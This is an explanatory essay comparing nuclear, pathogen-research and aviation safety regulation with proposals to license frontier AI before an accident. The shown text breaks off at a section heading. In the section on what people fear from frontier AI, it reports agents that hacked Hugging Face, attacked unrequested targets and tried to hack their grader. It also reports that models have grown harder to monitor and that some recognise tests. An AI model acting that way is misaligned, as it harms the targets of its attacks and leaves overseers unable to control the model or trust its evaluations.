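# Lessons from nuclear, biological and aviation safety regulation for setting limits on frontier AI before a catastrophe

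## Three safety regimes and why they are compared with AI

In the United States, someone must show that a nuclear power plant, an experiment with dangerous pathogens or a commercial airliner is safe enough before it is allowed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces this for reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft, while committees inside universities and laboratories do so for a large class of biological experiments. Since 2023, a number of AI executives, officials and scholars have asked for similar rules for frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies train these models with very large computing resources. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases such a model.

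### From proposal to permission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an independent federal agency that has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. It writes the safety rules, reviews applications, stations inspectors at the plants and can order an operator to shut down. In March 2008, for example, Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied to build and run two more reactors there. The application had to describe the site, the design, the accidents that might happen and the equipment that would contain them. NRC staff spent almost four years reviewing it, and a standing committee of outside experts gave its own opinion. The NRC certified Westinghouse's reactor design separately. The commissioners then held a hearing and in February 2012 voted four to one to grant the licence. The licence listed inspections and tests for the finished plant, and Southern Nuclear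 could load fuel only once the NRC found, in August 2022, that the first reactor had met those requirements. That reactor entered commercial service in July 2023.

Institutional biosafety committees work on a much smaller scale, and they are not government regulators. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, requires one at any institution that takes its money for work with engineered DNA or RNA. A committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It assesses the organism and the planned procedure, then sets the containment level, which ranges from level 1, an ordinary teaching laboratory, to level 4, where staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply. When Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to rebuild the influenza virus of the 1918 pandemic, the CDC's own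 biosafety committee and its animal-research committee reviewed the plan first. The work went ahead in 2005 at level 3 with extra precautions. Only Tumpey handled the virus, and he took an antiviral drug every day. The same institution proposed, reviewed and carried out the experiment, whereas a nuclear reactor needs a licence from a separate regulator.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets standards for the design, manufacture, maintenance and operation of civil aircraft. In March 2003 Boeing applied to it for a type certificate for the airliner that became the 787. A type certificate approves a design, and aircraft of that design cannot enter service without it. The FAA first decided which rules applied. Where existing rules did not adequately cover a feature, such as the aircraft's large lithium-ion batteries, it wrote special conditions. Boeing then had to show that the design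 met each rule, using calculations, ground tests and, from December 2009, test flights. FAA specialists logged about 200,000 hours on the project, although Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did part of the checking. The FAA issued the type certificate in August 2011. The factory, each aircraft and the airline need separate approvals.

### Permission, liability and voluntary standards

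All of this is advance regulation, meaning that the applicant has to meet the rules before the activity starts. Under liability, a court makes a company pay after it has done harm, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care. No official has to understand the technology beforehand, which is an advantage when the technology is new. But liability needs a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams from autumn 2026, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can deal with an explosion at a chemical plant, but that nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI developers describe. That argument covers only harms too large to compensate, so liability is still useful for smaller ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants both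 advance regulation and liability. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that a company that complies with AI legislation should still answer in court for harm it causes through carelessness.

A licence also differs from a voluntary standard because a regulator can withhold or revoke it, and anyone who operates without one breaks the law. A company that drops a voluntary standard risks little beyond its reputation. The AI safety accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Nine weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws and "no real enforcement".

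### What frontier AI is, and what people fear from it

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights over enormous quantities of text and other data until the model predicts that data well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Engineers discover many of its abilities by testing it after training, because they do not program them individually. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with access to software and networks. The frontier moves every few months, which makes it hard to define in law. Legislators have tended to define it by the amount of computation used in training; California's SB 53, from 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

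Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four dangers that mandatory tests should cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

The evidence is firmest for cyberattacks. In June, Amodei cited his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, writing that the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses had upended the security field worldwide. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the autumn's argument centred on this incident. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent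 encryption standards, though VandeHei and Allen add that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A column in Mint, *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, mentions an "apparently AI-aided" attack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, but this is weak evidence because AI's role is uncertain.

So there is good evidence of the ability to attack, but not of catastrophic damage. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost little. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, which he does not present as a calculation.

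For biological weapons, the public case relies more on expectation. In June Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, starts from the observation that a model able to help cure diseases could also help someone develop a biological weapon. People particularly fear that a model could, like a patient expert, guide someone with modest training through obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen. The usual reply is that a lack of laboratory skill, equipment and materials stops most would-be attackers, and that getting written instructions was never the main obstacle. Written tests of a model's knowledge cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what people manage to do in the laboratory.

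Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not choose and that people can no longer correct or stop them. The main example is again the Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes the agents there as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, and he reports milder incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere. He is also alarmed by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that then do the same, which he says has begun across the industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, concedes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Journalists at Axios found many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

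None of this amounts to humanity losing control. OpenAI was still able to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the summer's incidents, as it did in September. Informed people disagree widely about how far a contained failure predicts an uncontained one. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Common Dreams. The technology writer Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, places his own odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side". Neither estimate comes from a record of past cases, which an aviation regulator would want.

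Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two firms were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. They may be right about the motive, but several of the disclosures concern the companies' own failures, and outsiders would do better to check them than to dismiss them.

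### From the Senate in 2023 to the autumn of 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing on AI rules on 16 May 2023 that a US or global agency should license the most powerful systems. Christina Montgomery of IBM and the New York University professor Gary Marcus also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Altman wanted the agency to have the authority to "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*), and he also asked for tests before release. He said America should go first, but that "we do need something global" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

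He named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent, according to the historian Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. This conflated international inspection with national licensing. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects countries to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. It does not license reactors; national bodies such as the NRC do. Röhrlich also warns against simple analogies, noting that the American proposal for the IAEA served partly to legitimise a risky technology and to claim leadership in it.

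The nuclear comparison spread quickly in spring 2023. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced efforts and suggested a cap on how fast capabilities could grow each year. The same month, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. By June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had backed an IAEA-like watchdog, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023).

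Even some people who expected the worst from AI did not propose binding rules at first. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify stricter rules. He proposed a system modelled on the FAA, with outside tests for every model above a computing threshold and government power to block or reverse a release. He wrote that frontier models might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need harsher measures. By July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a regulatory plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed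 about Washington's role.

Calls for limits on AI became more frequent after Hugging Face. On 17 September Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. In early October a former safety lead at OpenAI compared AI with nuclear power plants. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes a call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases. Biosafety comes up less often, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes borrowing from it. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, as the CDC sets biosafety levels and the Department of Energy grades nuclear facilities. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI published new appeals for limits. By then, Anthropic had begun waiting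 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the wait as a "control rod", the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction.

### The same comparison, different requests

People who compare AI with nuclear reactors and airliners want different kinds of regulation. Some want licensing, or a public authority with equivalent power to refuse permission. Altman requested this in 2023. The Common Dreams article makes the same request and would delay AI companies' stock-market offerings until Congress acts. Amodei's FAA model is similar because the government could block a release, though private bodies under government inspection might do the testing. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also propose a new expert agency, but they want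 it to police competition and data protection as well because they think rules for a few frontier companies would leave most of the problems unaddressed.

Others draw on the nuclear industry's practice of mutual inspection. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at one another's plants, because a failure at one had damaged them all. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are hostages of one another in the same way. He proposes that they evaluate each other's models before deployment and agree on red lines, with the state as enforcer in the background. He admits that such a group could become a cartel. Hassabis's plan is similar, with a self-regulatory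 body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The nuclear operators' institute never replaced the NRC, however, and its members still need their licences.

Other proposals draw on international aviation regulation. Alan Tan, an aviation-law professor at the National University of Singapore, suggests in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that a UN treaty could in time create an agency like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards and leaves national regulators to enforce them. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers that model to the nuclear one because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Tan doubts that any such arrangement can work unless the United States and China commit first.

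Axios found staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who would stop training new models entirely, and other proposals would pause recursive self-improvement or prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lorica asks whether such a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then get ahead and because he believes that AI can be built safely. He asks instead for a slower pace, which, according to *'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times, includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help train the next. OpenAI goes further in one respect and wants limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, to be relaxed as safety techniques improve.

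David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, opposes all of this. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that only the largest laboratories could absorb its fixed costs, while firms with many small custom models could not.

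## Deciding whether to set limits before an accident

A legislature that wants limits on frontier AI can write them now, on the strength of forecasts and small incidents, or it can wait until an accident has shown what goes wrong. The argument for acting first has four premises:

1. Some harms are so large that nobody can undo them or pay for them afterwards.
2. A competent regulator takes years to build.
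3. Laws that a legislature writes in an emergency tend to be poor.
4. Companies and their investors become harder to restrain as time passes.

If all four claims are true, a legislature that waits will face the accident without a working regulator, write a bad law in a hurry and then struggle to impose it on a powerful industry. The damage may be permanent whatever the legislature does. The history of nuclear power and aviation strongly supports the claims that harm can be irreparable and that regulators take a long time to build, but it gives weaker support to the claims about emergency laws and entrenched companies.

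### Harm too large to pay for

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power before any large commercial plant had opened. In 1957 private insurers would cover up to $60 million of damage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could buy. That year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, an estimate of the worst accident a reactor could have. It assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water, its emergency cooling failed, and radioactive material escaped from the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the result as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

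Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official NRC history, reports that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the sum "rather arbitrarily" because he did not want to give the industry a blank cheque. The private and government cover together came to 8 percent of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. Liability alone would have left most victims of such an accident unpaid, so the premise held for nuclear power.

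The AEC could not supply a probability for such an accident. The experts it polled guessed about one per million years of reactor operation, but the agency admitted that nobody knew the true figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes Brookhaven National Laboratory's 1965 update of the work, in which the consequences looked worse because reactors had grown. One contractor estimated a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, which would have meant two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

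People who warn about AI catastrophes today are in much the same position, because they can describe a worst case but cannot say how likely it is. The size of a possible harm is a reason to look for protection in advance, but a legislature cannot judge from its size alone how much that protection is worth.

Early warning also does not guarantee strict rules. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act mainly to get reactors built, after General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped with insurance.

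### Years to build a regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed them. The AEC's staff soon wrote licensing procedures and operator qualifications, and by 1957 the agency had binding radiation limits. Engineering standards took much longer. Wellock dates the first draft of general design criteria for power plants to 1965. It had about two dozen criteria, and the next draft, in 1967, had 70. Until then the staff judged each application on its own merits, because reactor designs varied and nobody had much operating experience.

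Reactor orders then rose faster than the AEC could hire. From 1965 to 1970, according to Walker and Wellock, its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, which left each employee with nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities complained, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. In the 1950s, congressional staff had studied whether to move regulation to a separate agency and advised against it, chiefly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress did not create a separate agency until 1974.

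Building regulatory capacity early can also waste money. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recounts that Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s to prepare for a wave of new reactor applications. The wave did not arrive, and the agency had to shrink again. Still, an idle inspector costs much less than a plant that nobody has inspected properly, so the risk of waste is a reason to build capacity in stages, not to delay it.

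The time a regulator needs also depends on the expertise it starts with. The AEC had run its own experimental reactors, and the Federal Aviation Agency, founded in 1958, took over an existing aviation service and its staff. An AI regulator would start with much less, since most people who have trained frontier models work for the companies it would supervise.

### Laws written in a hurry

The best-known attack on emergency legislation comes from financial law. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared the Act's main rules on company management with existing research on whether such rules worked. One rule required every member of a company's audit committee to be independent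 of its management, and another stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. Most of the studies she reviewed gave little reason to expect either rule to help. She concluded that legislators had adopted proposals already in circulation without time to ask whether they fitted the problem. In later work she added that such laws are very hard to repeal, and proposed that they expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

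John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied that organised industries block reform in normal times, so a crisis may be the only chance to pass it. American aviation in the 1950s supports parts of both positions.

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Their flight plans crossed near the Grand Canyon, at heights 2,000 feet apart. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but controllers refused because the United plane was at that height. They then approved the crew's request to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds and told the crew about the United flight, but the clouds were high enough that the TWA plane ended up at 21,000 feet anyway. A controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both planes about 18 minutes before they met. He had no duty to warn them, because they were outside controlled airspace and pilots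 in clear weather were responsible for avoiding each other. The planes collided at about 10:31 a.m., killing all 128 people aboard.

Specialists had foreseen such a collision. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reports 80 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955, although none involved two large airliners. A programme to modernise air traffic control had begun in the late 1940s, but budget cuts and a dispute between civilian and military authorities slowed it. Four months before the collision, the director of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, warned that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a fatal crash between two large transport planes.

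President Eisenhower had by then appointed Edward Curtis to plan a new system. In May 1957, Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress gave modernisation more money but did not create the agency until after two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between military and civilian aircraft. *Air Law*, a contemporary note in the Michigan Law Review, says it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. Eisenhower asked for a bill on 13 June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

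Congress took only ten weeks to pass a law that reorganised a whole field of government, and the FAA it created still exists. Congress could move so fast because Curtis had worked out the design a year earlier. Emergency laws can therefore be good, but only if someone has done the thinking beforehand. This is a strong reason to prepare AI legislation now and a somewhat weaker reason to pass it now.

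### Companies with more to lose

An early nuclear case shows how investment puts pressure on a regulator. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's committee of outside experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the companies had already spent $8 million and that he intended to go to the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one in August to grant a conditional permit. Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, but there was no serious release of radiation.

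The sums in AI are far larger. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. The article predicts that once pension funds own shares in such companies, millions of households will have a stake in opposing a slowdown. Whether or not that happens, a company that must pay for its data centres even when it isn't using them has an incentive to keep going, because it loses money every week that it pauses.

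Regulators have managed to restrain industries that were already large. In the 1960s utilities refused to pay for equipment to cool the hot water that their plants discharged into rivers. By 1971 they were installing it at most new inland nuclear plants, because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity had come to cost more than cooling towers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for months, although utilities had spent large sums on dozens of unfinished reactors. Such late restraint tends to require a court case or an accident, and it costs more because companies have to alter what they have already built.

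Companies do not always become more opposed to regulation over time. Aircraft manufacturers wanted federal regulation in the 1920s because passengers' distrust hurt their business, and several AI executives ask for it today. Their requests may help a legislature act, provided it does not let the executives write the rules.

### What existed before each accident

None of the regimes in the table below began from nothing, and each accident exposed a gap that its rules had left.

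| Accident | What existed beforehand | What it missed | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Federal licences for pilots and aircraft since 1926; radar only near large airports | Fast airliners whose pilots could not see each other in time | More money for air traffic control; an independent aviation agency in 1958 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Licensing since 1954, design criteria, containment buildings, a separate regulator since 1975 | Small faults, misleading instruments, operator error | New training, at least two resident inspectors per plant, evacuation plans, analysis of incident reports |
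| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state supervision with little independence; no full containment building | A dangerous reactor design and a reckless test | Changes to similar reactors; treaties on accident warning and assistance in 1986, and on nuclear safety in 1994 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Licensing by an agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | A tsunami far above the height the plant could withstand | An independent regulator in 2012; stricter rules in 2013 that also bound existing plants |

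Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight and after crashes had killed many people. The Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. Thirty years later, pilots on long routes still relied largely on their eyes.

RSIS describes nuclear regulation as reactive too, because the first calls for it followed the bombing of Hiroshima. That is fair for weapons, but in the 1954 Atomic Energy Act Congress required licences for commercial reactors before any company had one to run. The Act is therefore the clearest precedent for setting limits before an accident, and Three Mile Island is the best test of how much such a law can achieve.

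The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps feeding the steam generators of a reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open and cooling water poured out as steam, but the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank. That level looked high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted.

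Before the Three Mile Island accident, the AEC and the NRC had prepared mainly for a break in a large pipe, which they assumed was the most likely way to lose cooling water. They paid much less attention to small failures that operators might make worse. Wellock notes that General Electric argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list of accidents left out small mishaps that could become serious, though the company was also arguing against tougher containment at the time. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The NRC later set up an office to do that, and NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* adds that authorities in other countries revised their training and control rooms as well.

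The containment building at Three Mile Island held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of one millirem of extra radiation, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Regulators had failed to foresee the cause of the accident, but the containment building they had insisted on in advance still protected the public.

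Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no such building. On 26 April 1986 its operators ran a test with safety systems switched off and lost control of the reactor. An explosion blew the top off the reactor and spread radioactive material across the Soviet Union and Europe. Walker and Wellock report that radioactive iodine levels around Three Mile Island, across the Atlantic, were three times as high after Chernobyl as after the local accident. Early accounts blamed the operators, but in 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it.

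The Fukushima accident shows that safety rules set early also need to be revised. Japan had licensed reactors for half a century when, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. The plant was designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. Its operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built new defences. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. A parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulator.

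Hassan Shahidi, who leads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that AI should build its safety system before a catastrophe instead of learning from accidents as aviation did. The nuclear record partly supports him. Precautions written in advance can limit the harm from accidents that nobody foresaw, but no regime has yet foreseen every accident.

### What an 18-month delay means for AI

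Eighteen months is an ordinary time to spend making a safety rule. In 1972 and 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held public hearings on emergency cooling systems for about that long. The hearings produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and led to some small but important changes to an interim rule.

The usual measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times during an 18-month delay, growing about 23-fold. If the best model at the start could handle a task that takes a person one working day, the best model at the end could handle one that takes 23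 working days, or about a month.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The factor is 64 if the doubling time is three months and about 6 if it is seven months. The result also assumes that the trend continues, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A 23-fold increase in task length does not mean that models are 23 times as dangerous. Most of the tasks involve software, and models fail half the time on tasks of the measured length. Breaking into a badly protected server may be a shorter task than rewriting an accounting system, but it can do more harm. The measure also leaves out the company's safeguards, who has access to the model, what the model can reach, and physical obstacles, which matter a great deal for biological weapons.

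The calculation does show how quickly a detailed rule could go out of date. If legislators choose their tests when they begin drafting, 18 months later those tests may suit models that companies no longer use. This is equally a reason to start soon and to keep most technical detail out of the law.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so bound up with the economy that change is slow and expensive. Opponents of early AI limits stress how little is known about the harms now, while supporters stress how hard it will be to change the technology later. Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose options that they could correct later and to look actively for signs that they had been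 wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

A legislature that acts early may set the wrong rule. Three Mile Island showed that reactor safety officials had spent years concentrating on large pipe breaks at the expense of other failures. A mistaken rule can waste effort and also draw attention away from other dangers, because companies and inspectors organise their work around it. The dangers from AI are less well understood than reactor accidents were in the 1970s. A law drafted around biological weapons might miss harm from large groups of AI agents, and a limit on computing power might miss a model that achieves the same abilities with less of it. Amodei gave a version of this argument when he explained why Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024.

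Early limits also delay benefits, and the people this harms are hard to identify. If a licensing dispute holds up a model that would have helped find a drug, the patients who needed the drug won't know about the delay. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it got started. David Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies here too.

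Romano's criticism of crisis laws applies even though no AI catastrophe has happened. A bill that Congress wrote in a few weeks after this summer's incidents would still be hurried. Legislators would know little about the causes and would probably turn to whatever plan was available, and the plans now available come largely from AI companies. Opponents can fairly add that a poor law passed before an accident would be as hard to repeal as one passed after it.

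These objections are strong against detailed and permanent rules but much weaker against collecting information, training inspectors or giving someone the authority to intervene, because those steps do not require correctly predicting how the harm will arise.

### Powers first, standards later

Supporters of early limits can therefore separate who has authority from what exact standard applies. Congress could create a regulator now with the power to demand information, inspect companies and halt dangerous work, and leave the tests and numerical limits to later regulations.

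Under the 1954 Act, the AEC needed only "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run without undue risk to the public to issue a construction permit, and it checked again before the plant started up. It could tighten its standards without a new statute. Its first radiation limits, which took effect in 1957, followed the advice of an expert committee. When the committee lowered its figures, the AEC adopted the new ones from 1961, and in 1971 it proposed design objectives that would cut permitted releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100.

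Some rules for AI already prepare for abilities that models do not yet have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers should define at least one level of risk beyond anything current models can reach, and estimate when models might reach it. For China, the paper recommends that developers commit in advance to precautions that take effect when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. It compares these precautions to building codes that require fire resistance, as opposed to fire escapes. Biologists similarly agreed on precautions for engineered DNA at Asilomar in 1975, before any known accident.

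A regulator with broad powers and few standards can use those powers badly. The US Atomic Energy Commission refused to show the governor of Michigan its experts' report on the Lake Erie reactor, then approved the reactor despite their doubts. Congress responded in 1957 by making the expert committee permanent by law and requiring public hearings and publication of the committee's reports on licence applications. The scandal was enough to prompt these reforms without an accident. An AI law could include the same protections from the start, along with a regulator that has no duty to promote the industry.

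Common Dreams warns that an administration might use licensing to extract favours from companies, such as unrestricted military access to their models. Requiring published reasons for licensing decisions and allowing appeals to the courts would make this harder, but would also slow the regulator down.

Romano's expiry dates could limit the damage from early mistakes, because Congress would have to look at the evidence again before renewing the law. They would also give the industry a scheduled opportunity to end the law by blocking its renewal. A safer variant would let detailed standards expire on a schedule while the regulator and its basic powers continued.

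It is harder to say how long a regulator should keep deciding case by case. The AEC did so for eleven years before it drafted general design criteria, and by the late 1960s it was approving plants five times the size of any that had operated. If an AI regulator took only two years to write its first standards, and the length of tasks that models could handle kept doubling every four months, then by the time it finished, models could handle tasks 64 times as long as when it started.

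## Checking where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could license every commercial reactor from the start because nobody could build one in secret. A reactor needs special fuel, a large site, plenty of water and years of construction, so the agency always knew whom to regulate. The same arrangement would work for AI only if developers were as easy to find. They mostly are while they train a frontier model, but people who later get copies of the model are harder to find.

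### Matching each rule to what makes it work

Any safety rule can be tested in the same way, by identifying the feature that makes it work in its own field and checking whether AI has that feature. Because each rule has to be tested separately, general claims that AI is nothing like nuclear power, or that it is just as dangerous, are never enough on their own to reject or justify a proposal.

The containment building at Three Mile Island protected the public from an accident that nobody had foreseen. This worked because all the radioactive material started in one place and had to get through the same walls to reach anyone. An AI model is confined in a similar way only while its weights stay on computers that the developer controls. A rule modelled on containment could therefore cover training and testing, when the developer can restrict the model's access to networks, but it would not work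 after the developer publishes the weights.

Regulation sometimes creates the conditions that a rule depends on. Aircraft designs change slowly partly because each change needs approval, and air traffic controllers keep airliners far apart. So if AI lacks a condition that a rule depends on, a legislature should also ask whether the law could create it, and what the drawbacks would be.

| Feature, and what it allows | Nuclear power | Pathogen research | Airliners | Frontier AI |
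|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs: inspectors can count them | Yes, enriched uranium | Weak; a small sample can grow into a large one | Partly; specialised engines and parts | Partly; advanced chips are scarce for now, but data and methods spread |
| Few, visible sites: a regulator can find everyone | Yes | No for most laboratories, yes for the most secure | Yes for factories and airports | Yes for the largest data centres, no for copies of a model |
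| A scientific theory of failure: experts can predict what breaks | Strong for the physics, weaker for human error | Partial; the effect of a mutation is hard to predict | Strong, with a long record of accidents | Weak |
| Slow design change: approval stays valid | Yes, over decades | Mixed; organisms can change within days | Yes, over years | No; new models arrive every few months |
| Harm that stays in one place: walls and evacuation help | Mostly, though Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders | Only until an infection escapes | Yes | No |
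| Difficulty of copying: a shutdown ends the danger | Yes | No; organisms reproduce | Yes | No, once others have the weights |
| A passive hazard: test results carry over to normal use | Yes | Mostly; pathogens evolve but do not recognise a test | Yes | No; agents choose actions, and some models recognise tests |

AI is more like a pathogen than a reactor or an airliner in how it can be copied and where its harm can spread, yet biosafety comes up least of the three fields in the public debate. Regulators cannot recall a virus once it escapes, so biological containment depends almost entirely on precautions taken beforehand.

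### Where AI differs most

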